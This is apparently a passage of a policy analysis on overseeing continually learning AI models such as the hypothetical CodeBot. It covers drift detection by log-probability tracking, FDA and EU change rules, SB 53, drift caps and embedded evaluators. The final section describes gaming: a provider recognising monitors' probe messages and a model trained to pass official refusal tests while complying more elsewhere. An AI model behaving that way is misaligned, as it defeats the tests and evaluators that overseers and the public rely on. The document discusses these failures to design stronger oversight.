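Business customers also test mainly for problems that affect them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers automatically block any new model version that fails their standards. Its examples of harmful changes include lower accuracy, broken output formats and refusals of requests that the model used to accept. A bank using CodeBot would quickly notice new refusals, but it has much less reason to check whether CodeBot has become more willing to write malware for strangers.

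### Why consumers get less protection

People who use a chatbot usually can't choose a fixed version or find out which version they are using. *Silent Updates* found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a service for developers disclosed the exact version running the chatbot. OpenAI updated chat-latest four times between late June and late November 2026.

Consumers sometimes get a choice of tone instead. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* noted that users could still select another style. That option helps someone who dislikes the new tone, but not someone whose chatbot has started giving worse medical information in the same friendly style.

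Consumers also rarely keep a set of old questions to ask again after each update. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the related problem that users may not understand why the same input now produces a different output. A programmer can run CodeBot's code to see if it works, but someone asking about a rash has no similar test and may not notice that the answer would have been different last month.

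When consumers do demand stability, they may demand the wrong kind, as many did when they protested for the return of the more flattering GPT-4o.

### Whether customers can catch a broken promise

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that a company has not announced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do it:

1. Send the model the same short message, the letter "x", every hour.
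2. Request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the chance the model gives a token.
3. Average each token's log probability over 24 requests, and compare it with the average over the next 24.
4. Flag a change if the difference is much larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

The averaging matters because log probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed. In tests on five open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary training. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA adapters, which change the weights much less. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on exam questions.

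Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly released weights, which several companies can host. They couldn't confirm what had changed. Two hosting companies declined to give details, and two other providers did not reply.

The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the average rate for all providers, they would have expected about six. If changes occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept these endpoints more stable than the average provider did, although the researchers set a high threshold and could have missed small changes.

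Customers may not be able to keep checking in this way. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, returned log probabilities. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them. In addition, *Silent Updates* found that six of nine providers had terms that banned or could discourage outside benchmarking.

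A promise to keep a model unchanged is also much easier to check than a promise to change it only a little. If CodeBot learns every day, Chauvin's method could flag a change every day. It would not show whether an update stayed within the developer's cap, because the first token of one answer reveals little about the average divergence over thousands of prompts. To check the cap, an outsider would need access to the reference model, the updated model and a representative set of prompts.

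The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, a code calculated from that version's files. If CodeBot's developer published a hash for every update, an evaluator could at least record which version it had tested.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

US medical-device regulation can limit changes to a product without prohibiting them all. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the original device. The maker can then make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations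 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken bones in X-rays:

- **The planned changes.** The company will retrain the software on images from new scanners. It will not extend it to other injuries.
- **The method for developing, validating and introducing them.** The company will collect images from at least five hospitals and keep a separate set for testing. It will release an update only if the software still finds at least 95% of fractures.
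- **An assessment of their impact.** The company explains how retraining could cause harm, for example by making the software worse on older scanners, and how its tests would catch this.

The numbers are invented, but a plan with numbers like these lets an inspector check what would otherwise be a general promise of safety. The final guidance also added a section on version control, according to the regulatory affairs group RAPS (2024). Without version records, neither the maker nor the FDA could tell which software a hospital was using when something went wrong.

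The scheme also rewards a company for staying within its limits. The company can make changes covered by its plan without a new application, while larger changes may need a fresh review. A company that wants to update quickly therefore has a commercial reason to write a plan it can follow. Competition puts less pressure on the limits because rivals selling the same kind of device in the US face the same regulator.

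It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. A plan of this kind suits occasional retraining better than continuous learning, because the maker has to describe the changes and how it will validate them before they happen. It could in principle cover automatic updates if each had to pass a fixed set of tests. A device that changed after every patient would be much harder to cover, because a single patient's result is weak evidence of whether the change made the software better or worse.

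The scheme also wouldn't transfer easily to CodeBot. The X-ray software has one task, and doctors can usually establish whether a bone was broken. CodeBot has thousands of uses, and its developer can't list every way that learning a new library might affect the rest of its behaviour. The developer could still promise in advance to leave CodeBot's refusals unchanged, specify how to test for this, and roll back any update that fails the test.

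### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, it must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Any later substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

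A provider could document an update cap and a set of release checks, then let the system learn within them. Loosening the cap later could require another assessment, so even the small loosenings that product testing encourages could take extra work.

The protection this gives depends on how narrow the original limits are. A provider might document such a wide range of permitted changes that it never needs another assessment. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outsider might not examine the range until a regulator investigates.

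Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring tool learns from how well new employees perform. If it wrongly rejects people who took career breaks, it will rarely receive data showing one of them succeeding, so nothing corrects the mistake. The provider has to reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain. An anchor wouldn't solve the problem if the original tool already had the bias, because it would keep later versions close to the original.

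The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until then, companies can build continual learning products without these rules in force.

An ordinary coding assistant would probably not be a high-risk system under the Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but *Silent Updates* points out that terms such as "material change" rarely come with a behavioural threshold. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for modifications, but it is based on computing power and written mostly for fine-tuning. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. One of CodeBot's daily updates would use very little computing power, even if it made the model much less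 likely to refuse.

### California's rule and daily updates

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, does cover changed models. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the report must appear at or before deployment. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

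For a model that changes daily, how often the developer must report depends on what counts as a substantial change. If every update counted, CodeBot's developer would have to file 365 reports a year, and few people would read them. But if the developer compared each day's model only with the previous day's, it might never have to file another report, however much CodeBot changed over the year. It makes more sense to compare each day's model with the last version the developer reported on.

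The law leaves much of this judgement to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Readers can criticise that rule, but they can't see the measurements the company applies it to. A rival could also choose a weaker rule.

The duty is only to publish a report, so even a clear trigger would not cap how far CodeBot can move. The duty could still discourage a company from loosening a limit if the report would be embarrassing. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in one incident. A chatbot that gradually became more flattering would probably not raise concerns about such risks.

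The bill's official summary also describes an earlier California law that requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they make each substantial modification available. A continually learning model adds to its training data every day, so the same question arises about what counts as substantial.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues see the same problem in current evaluations, which treat an AI system as fixed at release. According to the legal publication Lawfare, regulators can probably find ways to handle learning systems, but the trade-offs will differ from those for fixed models.

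### Limits on drift with automatic re-evaluation

The Oxford post that introduced CodeBot suggests a more direct rule, under which regulators would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested. Drifting too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation. This would limit the total change between evaluations, whatever the company's reason for the change. If the rule applied to every company in a market, it would still hold when one of them wanted to loosen its limits.

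How often evaluations happen depends on how the model drifts. Suppose CodeBot is 0.01 nats from its tested version after a month. A trigger at 0.01 nats would then mean twelve evaluations a year. With a trigger at 0.04 nats, there would be six a year if the model kept drifting in the same direction, because divergence would grow roughly with the square of time and reach 0.04 nats after two months. If the updates went in random directions, divergence would grow roughly in proportion to time and take four months to reach 0.04 nats, so there would be three evaluations a year.

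A single measure of average change can miss a large change on a few dangerous prompts, so *Silent Updates* proposes separate triggers with different consequences. A large shift in ability or in refusals on a fixed safety test would require a full re-evaluation. A broader drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to another part of the product, such as its instructions or filters, would require a logged disclosure. This last trigger would cover notes and memory systems that don't change the model's weights. The paper's thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has established how much drift is dangerous.

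The re-evaluation also needs a fixed standard, such as a minimum refusal rate, so that small falls don't add up over several approvals.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests other measures, including keeping detailed logs of what a model learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and giving regulators a continuous view of the model's behaviour. It hopes researchers will be able to identify the internal features behind refusals and check after every update that those features still work. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts and reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The initiative acknowledges that these measures are undeveloped and that the tools for checking internal features do not exist yet.

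Another problem is that CodeBot might learn from the tests themselves. The developer can leave official test conversations out of the training data. But a regulator may want to test CodeBot through ordinary accounts, so that it behaves as it would for the public. The developer can't exclude those conversations without knowing which they are.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could see what customers and most regulators can't. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

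An embedded evaluator could indirectly help keep CodeBot's learning limits in place by letting rivals learn of a loosened limit in time to respond. With access to the training settings, the evaluator would know if β had fallen from 0.25 to 0.2, and could check whether a release test had become easier. In the earlier two-company example, quarterly reports would be frequent enough to deter a patient company from loosening its limits, but not one that cares mostly about the next few months' profit.

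Evaluators can help hold the limits in place only if they are allowed to report to someone outside the company. If they report only to its managers, rivals learn nothing and the public still has to trust the company. If they can publicly report that a company has loosened its limits but can't stop it, they discourage loosening mainly because the company would be embarrassed and its rivals might loosen their limits too. The power to delay a release would be a stronger deterrent, but a company would be less likely to grant it voluntarily.

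The pledges are also weaker than a law, since a company can withdraw them when they become burdensome. Anthropic reserved the right to revise its earlier safety policy and later revised it. But outsiders are more likely to notice a company ending an evaluator's access than lowering β, so they would at least have a reason to ask what had changed.

An evaluator couldn't study every version of a model that updates every five hours. It would make more sense to check the limits, the logs and a random sample of updates, as a financial auditor checks a sample of transactions. The evaluator should choose the sample without telling the company in advance.

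### Gaming, delay and large firms

A company that has to pass a particular test has a reason to train for it. CodeBot's developer could keep the refusal rate high on the official set of harmful requests while the model complied more often with similar requests outside that set. *Silent Updates* suggests, as a partial solution, changing the tests regularly and letting trusted outsiders use private ones. Companies can also try to fool outside monitors. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise the message they send every hour and return consistent answers to it, though getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

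Review also takes time, which leaves a model with older information. It can make users less safe if it delays the repair of a dangerous fault. A sensible rule would let a company return to an approved version immediately, since evaluators have already tested it. New fixes could be released faster than ordinary updates and fully evaluated afterwards, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary updates as urgent fixes.

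Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If a re-evaluation costs $200,000 and CodeBot needs six a year, the annual bill is $1.2 million, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $1.2 billion and 12% for one earning $10 million. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 partly does through its revenue threshold, reduces this burden, but it also allows loosely limited models into the market, where they might attract customers from companies that must follow the rules.

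The same cap can also block more learning for a company with a weaker reference model, because a model has to diverge further to learn tasks it rarely solves. A large company can train a better reference model and have it evaluated. A small company may not be able to afford that, and learning from its users could be its cheapest way to catch up. Regulators could let it use a larger cap on narrow tasks with reliable tests, while holding it to the same minimum standards for refusals as everyone else.
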